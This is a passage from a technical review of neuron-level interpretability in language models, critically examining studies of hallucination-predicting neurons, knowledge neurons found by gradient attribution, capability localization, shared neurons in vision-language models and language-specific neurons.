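Developers made the six assistant models by fine-tuning pretrained base models. To test whether the H-neurons existed before fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues applied each probe to the corresponding base model without retraining the probe. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. All six probes scored above 0.5 on all three datasets tested, and the two for Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. So the neurons already predicted false answers before fine-tuning, though this doesn't show that they affected compliance then.

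Gao and colleagues also compared the neurons' weights before and after fine-tuning and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). Random neurons would average 0.5. The H-neurons of Mistral Small averaged about 0.97, so they were among the neurons that changed least. The tendency was weaker in the Gemma and Llama models, with averages above 0.58. The comparison covers each neuron's output weights and one of its two sets of input weights. It omits the other set, k, which largely determines when the neuron is active.

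### A re-test with five diagnostics

Zou and Hastie showed in 2005 that an L1 penalty selects arbitrarily from groups of correlated variables. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this had happened with the H-neurons. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, using questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical) and NQ-Open (from the web).

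The neurons again predicted false answers. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ, and four gave 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's figures were somewhat lower on all three. Cavus and colleagues write that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare their AUROC minus 0.5 with a different measure, the original difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so some responses they labelled as hallucinations may have been refusals.

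The number of neurons a sparse probe selects depends on the penalty as well as the model. Gao and colleagues tried several values of the penalty λ and kept the one with the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed. Cavus and colleagues used one fixed value. For the same model and trivia dataset, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons, and Cavus and colleagues selected nine.

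Three of the five diagnostics examine the selection on a single dataset. The table shows the results for Gemma. For TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues used a separate run, which selected ten neurons.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled runs | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
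| Selected neurons that an L2 probe also ranks at the top | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close partner that the probe left out. A partner with a correlation of 0.7 would be an imperfect substitute, since it accounts for only about half of the variation in the selected neuron, but the highest correlations reached 0.973. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such partners. If most do, the finding describes feed-forward layers in general, but the probe's selection would be just as arbitrary.

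To calculate the overlap figures, they fitted the probe five times to random resamples of the training data and compared the selections in pairs. They divided the number of neurons in both selections by the number in at least one. If two selections are the same size, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about 64% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. Much of each list therefore stays the same when the examples change, but a sizeable part is replaced. The last row compares the list with the same number of top-ranked neurons from an L2 probe. Only 3 of the 22 appear in both, as one would expect if the L1 probe puts all the weight on one neuron in a correlated group while the L2 probe spreads it across the group.

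Another diagnostic compares the lists for different datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron was on all three lists. Cavus and colleagues calculate that two lists drawn at random from 348,160 neurons would be extremely unlikely to share four. This is a weak test, since even one shared neuron would have a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is a better candidate for a general role because it was on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ.

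The best evidence that other neurons carry the same information comes from testing probes on datasets they were not trained on. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two datasets' lists had no neurons in common. The TriviaQA probe reached 0.721 on NQ-Open, slightly above the 0.702 for NQ-Open's own probe in the same round of tests. The BioASQ probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset but reached only 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two, so it may rely partly on something peculiar to biomedical questions.

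### Suppressing the neurons again

The remaining diagnostic tests whether the neurons affect the model's answers. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and compared the results with those from zeroing random neurons in the same layers, using 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Share of correct answers | No intervention | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons | Selected neurons doubled |
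|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

Suppressing Gemma's nine neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant and beyond the random control. But their McNemar's test compares the answers under suppression with the answers under no intervention, so its p-values (p < 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) don't measure whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones. On 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A paired test of the selected and random conditions would be needed to determine whether the one-point difference between them is real. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons slightly raised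 accuracy, which shows how much such small effects can fluctuate.

The model also gave fewer correct answers without these neurons, which fits poorly with the name "hallucination neurons". It may have declined to answer more often, which the scoring counts as wrong. Or the intervention may have done general damage, which Cavus and colleagues say they cannot rule out because they did not test the model's other abilities. They suggest that future work use a stricter control by suppressing neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If suppressing those neurons had the same effect, the selected neurons would have no special role.

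An untrained network would be another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. The H-neurons' accuracy on new questions protects against that mistake, but not against treating one of many equally good explanations as the only one. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test a finding against explicit alternatives.

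### Superposition and learned features

Correlated neurons may be parts of one larger unit. According to the theory of superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point, each concept moves the point away from the centre in its own direction, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Later layers can detect a concept from its direction, even though neither neuron represents any single concept on its own.

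Superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together. If two arrows that are not neighbours are both active at full strength, their sum points exactly along the arrow between them, at 62% of full strength, so the network may detect a concept that is absent. If a model used superposition to represent uncertainty about an answer, many neurons would vary with that uncertainty, and an L1 probe would keep a few of them more or less by chance.

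Researchers who accept this theory usually study learned features instead of neurons. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with knowledge neurons, which are neurons selected for a given fact using gradients, in two Gemma 2 models. Removing the most active features lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85% of its original value, almost twice as much as removing the neurons. Removing only the top feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron.

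The features were also easier to describe. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini predict when a unit would be active and correlated its predictions with the actual activity. The correlation was about 0.6 for features and about 0.15 for neurons. Features for a group of facts were inactive on unrelated facts, while the neurons were active on both the group and the unrelated facts.

The strongest features came from the residual stream, where one direction can combine the output of many neurons and heads from all earlier layers. Removing such a feature is a much bigger intervention than silencing one neuron, which makes their effects hard to compare fairly. Features from within the feed-forward layers had an effect only about a tenth smaller, but each also spans many neurons. Chen and colleagues removed features by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them,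 so reconstruction errors may account for part of the damage.

### The 2026 case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the entries of a feed-forward layer's output vector instead of the activations of its hidden units. They tested both in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Switching to hidden units made the set of units needed for the task about 100 times smaller, and a better gradient method closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

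About 200 neurons were then enough to produce subject-verb agreement. Fixing all the other neurons at their averages only slightly weakened the model's preference for the correct verb, while fixing just these 200 nearly eliminated it. This shows that a small set of neurons can account for a skill as well as a small set of features can. But agreement in template sentences is a very narrow skill, and the result doesn't show that the neurons are interpretable.

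Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes that stronger claim in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to consist of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will squeeze unrelated concepts together. Cammarata instead found, in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

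Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job. That flexibility is the main weakness of the argument. A critic could call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated concepts, and the neuron's history would not show who was right.

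Other researchers have been sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the blocks in use raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some mix unrelated roles. Given a written description of a neuron,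 another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text for comparison makes the task fairly easy.

The 92.2% figure does not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for a token when error was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

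In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the author of the fourth Gospel and on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Judged by its inputs, it mixes two unrelated topics, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

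In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for their meaning, based on what activates them and what they add, without training on labelled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text less accurately than trained classifiers did, but adding their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So individual neurons can be understandable even when a model spreads a piece of knowledge over many of them. If the same is true of whatever the H-neurons track, an L1 probe could find nine understandable neurons and still miss most of the ones that matter.

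## Neurons located by gradient attribution

Gradient attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's answer, whereas skill neurons and sparse probes are based on what a neuron's activity predicts. A neuron that predicts the label perfectly but has no effect on the answer would have an attribution of zero.

### Integrated gradients on one neuron

One backward pass gives the gradients of all neurons, which takes much less compute than silencing them one at a time. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current activation. Once a neuron is active enough, making it more active may not change the answer, even if silencing it would.

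Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, therefore used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients between zero and the neuron's actual activation. Let a be the actual activation, P(z) the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets the activation to z, and P′(z) the gradient at that point. With 20 equal steps, the neuron's attribution is

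(a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4. As the activation rises from 0 to 2, the answer's probability rises steadily from 10% to 70%, a gradient of 0.3, and then stays at 70%. The gradient at 4 is zero, so judging the neuron by that gradient alone would miss its effect. Dividing the range from 0 to 4 into 20 equal steps gives ten steps with a gradient of 0.3 and ten with a gradient of zero. These gradients sum to 3, and multiplying by 4/20 gives an attribution of 0.6, which is how much the probability would fall if the activation were set to 0. A single gradient can also overstate a neuron's importance. A second neuron with an activation of 0.1 and a constant gradient of 0.5 would look more important than the first by gradient alone, but its attribution is only 0.05.

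The match with ablation is expected because, if only one neuron changes, the sum approaches P(a) − P(0), the effect of zero ablation, as the steps get smaller. In practice the two can differ. Dai and colleagues' program must have raised many neurons together, because it needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, and raising each of the model's 36,864 neurons separately would have taken about 6.6 million runs, far too many for that time. The scores then divide a joint effect among the neurons. Like zero ablation, attribution also has the weakness that a neuron whose activation hardly varies can get a high score for its constant part.

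### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues looked for neurons associated with individual facts in BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words. They did not fine-tune the model, so any such neurons came from pretraining. They had BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The dataset contained 27,738 facts covering 34 relations (types of fact), with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation.

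For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose attribution was more than a fifth of the highest one. Some of these neurons might respond to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt, so the researchers kept only those that recurred in a large share of the fact's wordings. They set this share at 70%, then adjusted it by five percentage points at a time until the facts in each relation had between two and five neurons on average. The overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore reflects their target and doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

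They ran the same procedure using each neuron's activation instead of its attribution. The last two rows of the table give relative changes, so a 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
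| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change with their activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The neurons chosen by attribution clearly affect the answer, and they differ from one relation to another. However, the neurons chosen by activation are a weak baseline. Two unrelated facts share about half of them, so many are probably active whatever BERT reads. Random neurons from the same layers as the knowledge neurons would have been a better control, especially since most knowledge neurons are in the top layers.

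Dai and colleagues also measured the knowledge neurons' activation on sentences from the web. It averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer, with a random word masked. But a neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a place name would produce the same difference. Their individual examples are more convincing. The neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence describing Dublin as the capital and largest city of Ireland, but −0.30 on one that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin in an advertisement for the "Dublin experience".

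### Neurons for grammatical number

The paraphrase filter removes neurons that vary with the wording and keeps those that respond to something all the prompts share. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to search for neurons related to grammar instead of facts. They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, such as "those horses", into 1,000 different sentences and had BERT supply the determiner.

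Gradient attribution identified one neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers for every combination with "these" or "those". It identified another, in the eleventh layer, for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The first neuron never appeared for singular determiners, nor the second for plural ones. By the measures Niu and colleagues used, grammar was about as localised as facts. To narrow the results to between two and five neurons, they had to set the share of prompts in which a neuron must appear at 62% to 78% for six tests of determiners, and at 52% to 81% for six factual relations.

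Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used to find it, such as "both" and "several", and made most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that this does not amount to knowledge of a rule or a fact.

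They also found that the edits rarely changed BERT's choice. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of cases before the edits and 94.8% after, and in three similar tests accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. For facts, they cite earlier experiments in which editing knowledge neurons made the model give a new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. In 2023, Hase and colleagues had found a related mismatch between the layers where tracing locates a fact and the layers where editing works best.

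The probability of an answer can fall without changing which answer the model gives. If "Dublin" falls from 60% to 43% and the nearest rival has 20%, BERT still answers "Dublin". Changing even 5% of the choices is also remarkable for so few neurons. So the method finds neurons with specific effects, and the dispute is largely about what to call them. The filter cannot settle this, because all the wordings of a fact share the subject, the relation and the answer. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in any text about Ireland would pass. Comparing facts that have the same answer but different relations, such as Ireland's capital and a writer's birthplace, would help distinguish a neuron for a fact from one for a word.

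### Different wordings, different neurons

If a few neurons store a fact, the search should find roughly the same ones however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, using Dai and colleagues' method and two later ones. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons located for more than one wording by the number located for at least one. They counted a fact as inconsistent if this ratio fell below a fixed cut-off. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent by all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B.

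These percentages depend on the cut-off, but the scores are low even for the "consistent" facts. With the original method, those facts averaged 0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.16 in LLaMA3-8B, so about four-fifths of the neurons located for a consistent fact turned up for only one of its wordings. Inconsistent facts averaged 0.03.

Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. In LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact hardly affected its other wordings. The score for generalising to them was 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50 and roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

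One reply from defenders of knowledge neurons is that Dai and colleagues expected the filter to remove most of the neurons found for a single wording, and measured the effect of those that remained. This works for facts where some neurons remain, but in LLaMA3-8B there may often be almost none.

Chen and colleagues instead propose that neurons belong to a query, meaning a particular way of asking, and that attention selects the neurons the model uses to answer it. An editing method based on this idea erased facts 8% and 9% better than two baselines in LLaMA3-8B. The proposal fits their data, but much of the original claim is lost, because an engineer removing a fact would have to find the neurons for every way of asking about it.

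A third reply is that the neurons are redundant. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which have little effect when silenced one at a time but lower the answer's probability when silenced in pairs. Redundancy would explain why different prompts lead to different neurons and why editing a few of them often fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise notes that transformers can process the same information in many components, depending on the input. But the test for degenerate pairs is too lenient. If each neuron alone lowers the probability by slightly less than the cut-off, the pair will pass the test even if their effects simply add together. To show redundancy, the joint effect would have to be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

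### From single facts to whole tasks

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that individual facts have no fixed location in a model but that capabilities do. They first repeated the paraphrase test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using GPT-4o to reword each of 1,000 facts four times. The search found an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt, and the neurons for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37.3%.

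Huang and colleagues also compared the located neurons with equally many random ones. Doubling activations raised the answer's probability for 85.1% of facts with the located neurons and 72.3% with random ones. Setting activations to zero lowered the probability more often with random neurons (82.6% of facts) than with the located ones (72.4%). This is weaker evidence against knowledge neurons than it appears, because the comparison counted only the direction of each change, so a fall of 0.1% counted as much as a fall of 30%.

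To locate a capability, they averaged each neuron's integrated gradients over all the tokens of the correct answers and all the examples in a dataset. They then kept neurons whose average was very high or very low compared with the rest, so the selection can include neurons that work against the correct answer, like those Li and colleagues found. In Llama2-7B, they selected between 0.11% and 0.19% of neurons, or roughly 400 to 700.

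Huang and colleagues split GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, into two halves and used each to locate neurons. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap was between 83.62% and 98.32%. They contrast this with the 37.3% overlap for facts, but the comparison is unequal because the neurons for a fact came from a single sentence, while those for each half of GSM8K came from 800 problems. Averaging over that many problems removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them. Li and Subramani's finding that few neurons matter in most examples of a task suggests that neurons located from two single maths problems might not overlap much either. The high overlap between halves shows that the average is stable, but not that the model needs those neurons.

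In Llama2-13B, silencing the located neurons lowered accuracy at recognising emotions in text from 31.96% to 5.38%, and the score on a dataset of program code from 45.95% to 18.06%. Silencing random neurons had almost no effect on the code score and slightly raised accuracy on emotions. The maths result is uninformative because the untrained models solved almost none of the problems. The emotion result may also exaggerate how much the located neurons contribute to the ability to recognise emotions. A model that had lost this ability would still sometimes be right by chance, but when Huang and colleagues used a looser cut-off and silenced more neurons, accuracy fell to 0.33% in this model and to zero in Llama2-7B. The models had probably stopped producing the expected labels at all.

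Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned only some of the neurons in Llama2-7B, as Leng and Xiong had done with their model. The table gives scores in percent after ten passes through the training data.

| Neurons trained | Maths | Emotions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |
| 0.15% chosen at random | 5.3 | 15.0 | 53.1 |
| The 0.15% located | 25.8 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| The other 99.85%, with the located neurons at zero | 25.1 | 50.0 | 46.5 |

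Training the located neurons worked far better than training random ones on maths and emotions. But when those neurons were silenced (last row), the rest of the network learned maths almost as well and emotions better, which counts against the idea that these capabilities reside in the located neurons. Only the score on code remained clearly lower. Random neurons also did nearly as well when more of them were trained. With the looser cut-off, they reached 23.8% on maths, against 26.3% for the located ones. Gradient attribution seems to find neurons through which a model can learn a task quickly, but other neurons can learn it too.

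The evidence that the neurons are specific to a capability is mixed. Training the neurons located on GSM8K improved performance on a second maths dataset, MetaMath, by 22% and had little effect on other tasks. This is a weak test because many MetaMath questions are rewritten versions of GSM8K questions. Huang and colleagues also found considerable overlap between the neurons for maths and those for emotions, which they attribute to shared abilities such as comprehension. The overlap could equally come from neurons that help the model produce any kind of answer.

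### Shared neurons in vision-language models

Giving a model the same inputs for every task makes it easier to measure how much each task depends on neurons it shares with the others. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) did this with two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They selected 12,000 photographs and, changing only the instructions, gave the models four tasks on each: answering a question about it, reading text in it, writing a caption, and picking the matching caption from a list (retrieval). They used 7,000 of the images to locate neurons and another 3,000 to test them.

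Their method uses no gradients. They first find the attention heads that matter most for a task by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. For each neuron, they then calculate how strongly its contribution to the residual stream directly favours the words of the correct answer. Finally, they disable the important heads one at a time and measure how much each neuron's support for the correct answer falls. A neuron ranks high if it turns information from those heads into support for that answer.

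Silencing the top 1% of neurons in Wang, Hu and Jiang's ranking lowered performance on questions about images by 27.3% of its original value in LLaVA and 36.5% in Qwen. The drops were 20.8% and 24.5% with a gradient-based ranking, and 0.9% and 2.5% with random neurons. Much of the advantage over gradients comes from the attention heads, since leaving them out of the ranking reduced the drops to 10.2% and 11.0%. The method was also more than five times as fast as the gradient-based one.

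They then sorted the top 1% for each task into neurons on only that task's list and neurons shared by two, three or all four tasks, and silenced each group separately. The table gives the relative fall in performance in percent, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen. The random groups are the same size as the most damaging shared group.

| Task | On this task's list only | Most damaging shared group | On all four lists | Random |
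|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5.9 / 14.8 | 10.7 / 26.0 (with retrieval) | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
| Reading text | 6.5 / 9.2 | 9.8 / 12.5 (with questions) | 0.2 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 1.7 |
| Captions | 6.2 / 7.4 | 14.3 / 16.1 (with questions and reading) | 3.9 / 5.3 | −1.1 / 2.3 |
| Retrieval | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.3 / 3.4 (with questions) | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

Wang, Hu and Jiang conclude that shared neurons, particularly those shared with question answering, matter more than task-specific ones, but their full results support a narrower claim. Each task has seven shared groups, and for every task in both models, exactly one of the seven reduced performance more when silenced than the task-specific neurons did. Silencing the other six did less damage, and in some cases improved performance. However, most of the located neurons were task-specific and the shared groups were much smaller, so a shared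 neuron may matter more on average than a task-specific one. The study does not report the performance loss per neuron.

The damaging groups involve different tasks, and neurons common to all four have little effect, so the shared neurons are probably not just units that the model needs for everything. A task may depend on several partly overlapping groups, in which case a search for neurons unique to it would miss some of the most important ones.

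Wang, Hu and Jiang report that the same shared groups dominated on other datasets, with falls of 36.5%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 5.35% for the four tasks. These figures need checking because they are identical to those for silencing the entire top 1% in Qwen on the original images. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error.

In a further experiment on captions, Wang, Hu and Jiang covered up the writing that appeared in many of the photographs, such as shop signs, and repeated the ablation. In LLaVA, silencing the neurons that captions share with both questions and reading then lowered performance by 4.4% instead of 14.3%. Silencing those that captions share with questions but not reading lowered it by 11.0% instead of 5.0%. The same reversal occurred in Qwen. The instruction to write a caption was the same, but captioning depended most on different neurons because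 there was no longer any text to read.

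## Language-specific neurons under three kinds of test

A skill such as captioning is hard to separate from everything else a model does with the same input. Languages are easier to study because an experimenter can translate a text without changing its meaning. Researchers have looked for language-specific neurons by recording activity, computing attributions and measuring the effect of ablation, and their results conflict.

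### Neurons that are active in one language

Tang and colleagues developed a method based on activity, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran pretrained models on Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, with 100 million tokens per language, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. This gives one probability per language. Dividing each probability by their sum gives shares q₁ to q_L that add up to one, and the neuron's score is the entropy of these shares:

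LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_L log q_L)

The score is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language, and log L for a neuron that is active equally often in all L languages. The table shows four invented neurons and three languages, using natural logarithms.

| Neuron | Active in French | Active in English | Active in Chinese | Shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 4% | 4% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
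| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| C | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 |

Neuron A is a French neuron. Neuron C has the same score but is inactive on 91% of French tokens. To exclude neurons like C, Tang and colleagues required an activation probability above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. A neuron like D can count as specific to two languages. The LAPE score depends only on whether activations are positive, so Neuron B would get the highest possible score even if its activations were three times as large in French.

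Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, which gave about 23,000 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2. The cut-off determines this number, so it doesn't show how many neurons the languages need. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. About 7,000 were in the second of the 80 layers and more than 1,000 in each of the last four, compared with roughly 100 in each layer from the fifth to the 47th. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) also found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers, whatever the size of the model.

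This fits the idea that a model converts its input into a representation common to all languages and converts the result back at the end. Tang and colleagues compared the model's vectors for translations of the same question. The vectors quickly became more similar in the early layers and less similar again towards the end. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language-specific neurons carry out these conversions. It reports that the neurons that move vectors from the common representation towards an output language are distributed much like language-specific ones. But not every model has many language-specific neurons at both ends. In BLOOM-7B, whose training data was more evenly balanced between languages, Tang and colleagues counted at most five in the first nine of 30 layers and hundreds in each of the last few.

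### Silencing the LAPE neurons

To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Tang and colleagues silenced the neurons for one language at a time by setting their activations to zero, then measured perplexity in every language. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had silenced. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed the same pattern. Chinese and Japanese were an exception. They shared about 25% of their neurons, perhaps because they have many characters in common, and silencing the neurons for either language harmed performance in both.

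The damage was less specific when the model had to write whole answers. GPT-4 graded answers by the largest LLaMA-2 model from 1 to 10. Silencing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but silencing the Spanish neurons lowered it almost as much, to 2.57. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.96 and the Spanish score by 1.02. Silencing random neurons changed no score by more than 0.26, so the located neurons do affect the answers, but several languages depend on them.

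In one example, Tang and colleagues silenced the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe standing on the summit of Everest. The model still gave a sensible answer, in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. The neurons seem to have affected the answer's language and script more than its content.

Tang and colleagues also tried to locate languages by fine-tuning. They trained a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language and measured how much every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers changed. They then set 1% of the weights to zero, choosing those that had changed little in one or two languages and a lot in the others. This produced no clear pattern by language.

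This failure is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. Instruction tuning mostly teaches a way of answering, and the rule selected weights that training in the target language had left nearly unchanged. Zeroing scattered weights also differs from silencing whole neurons. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports more success with gradients. The researchers added up each weight's gradients during fine-tuning and zeroed the weights important for only one of three languages. This damaged next-word prediction more selectively than zeroing the weights important for all three.

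### Neurons chosen by their effect on the model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, selected neurons by ablation. They calculated how much a layer's output would change if each neuron were deactivated, and kept those whose effect exceeded a threshold in every document of a given language. They included the rows and columns of attention matrices as well as feed-forward neurons.

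Disabling about 0.13% of these units cut the average news summarisation score of Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA-2, from 26.6 to 0.37 across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, while disabling random units left it at 26.7. This shows that the units are necessary but not that they are specific, because a unit that matters in every French document may matter in every English one too. Zhao and colleagues found better evidence of specificity when they disabled the language-specific units only in the layers they associate with understanding the question. Reading comprehension stayed stable in English but fell by 14% in other languages.

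*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) is the main attribution study. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it so that the total stays the same. A neuron's relevance for a text is the sum of its shares over the text's tokens.

Le and Li did not simply choose the neurons with the highest relevance. They looked at how a neuron's relevance R varies across texts in one language and calculated its kurtosis:

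kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

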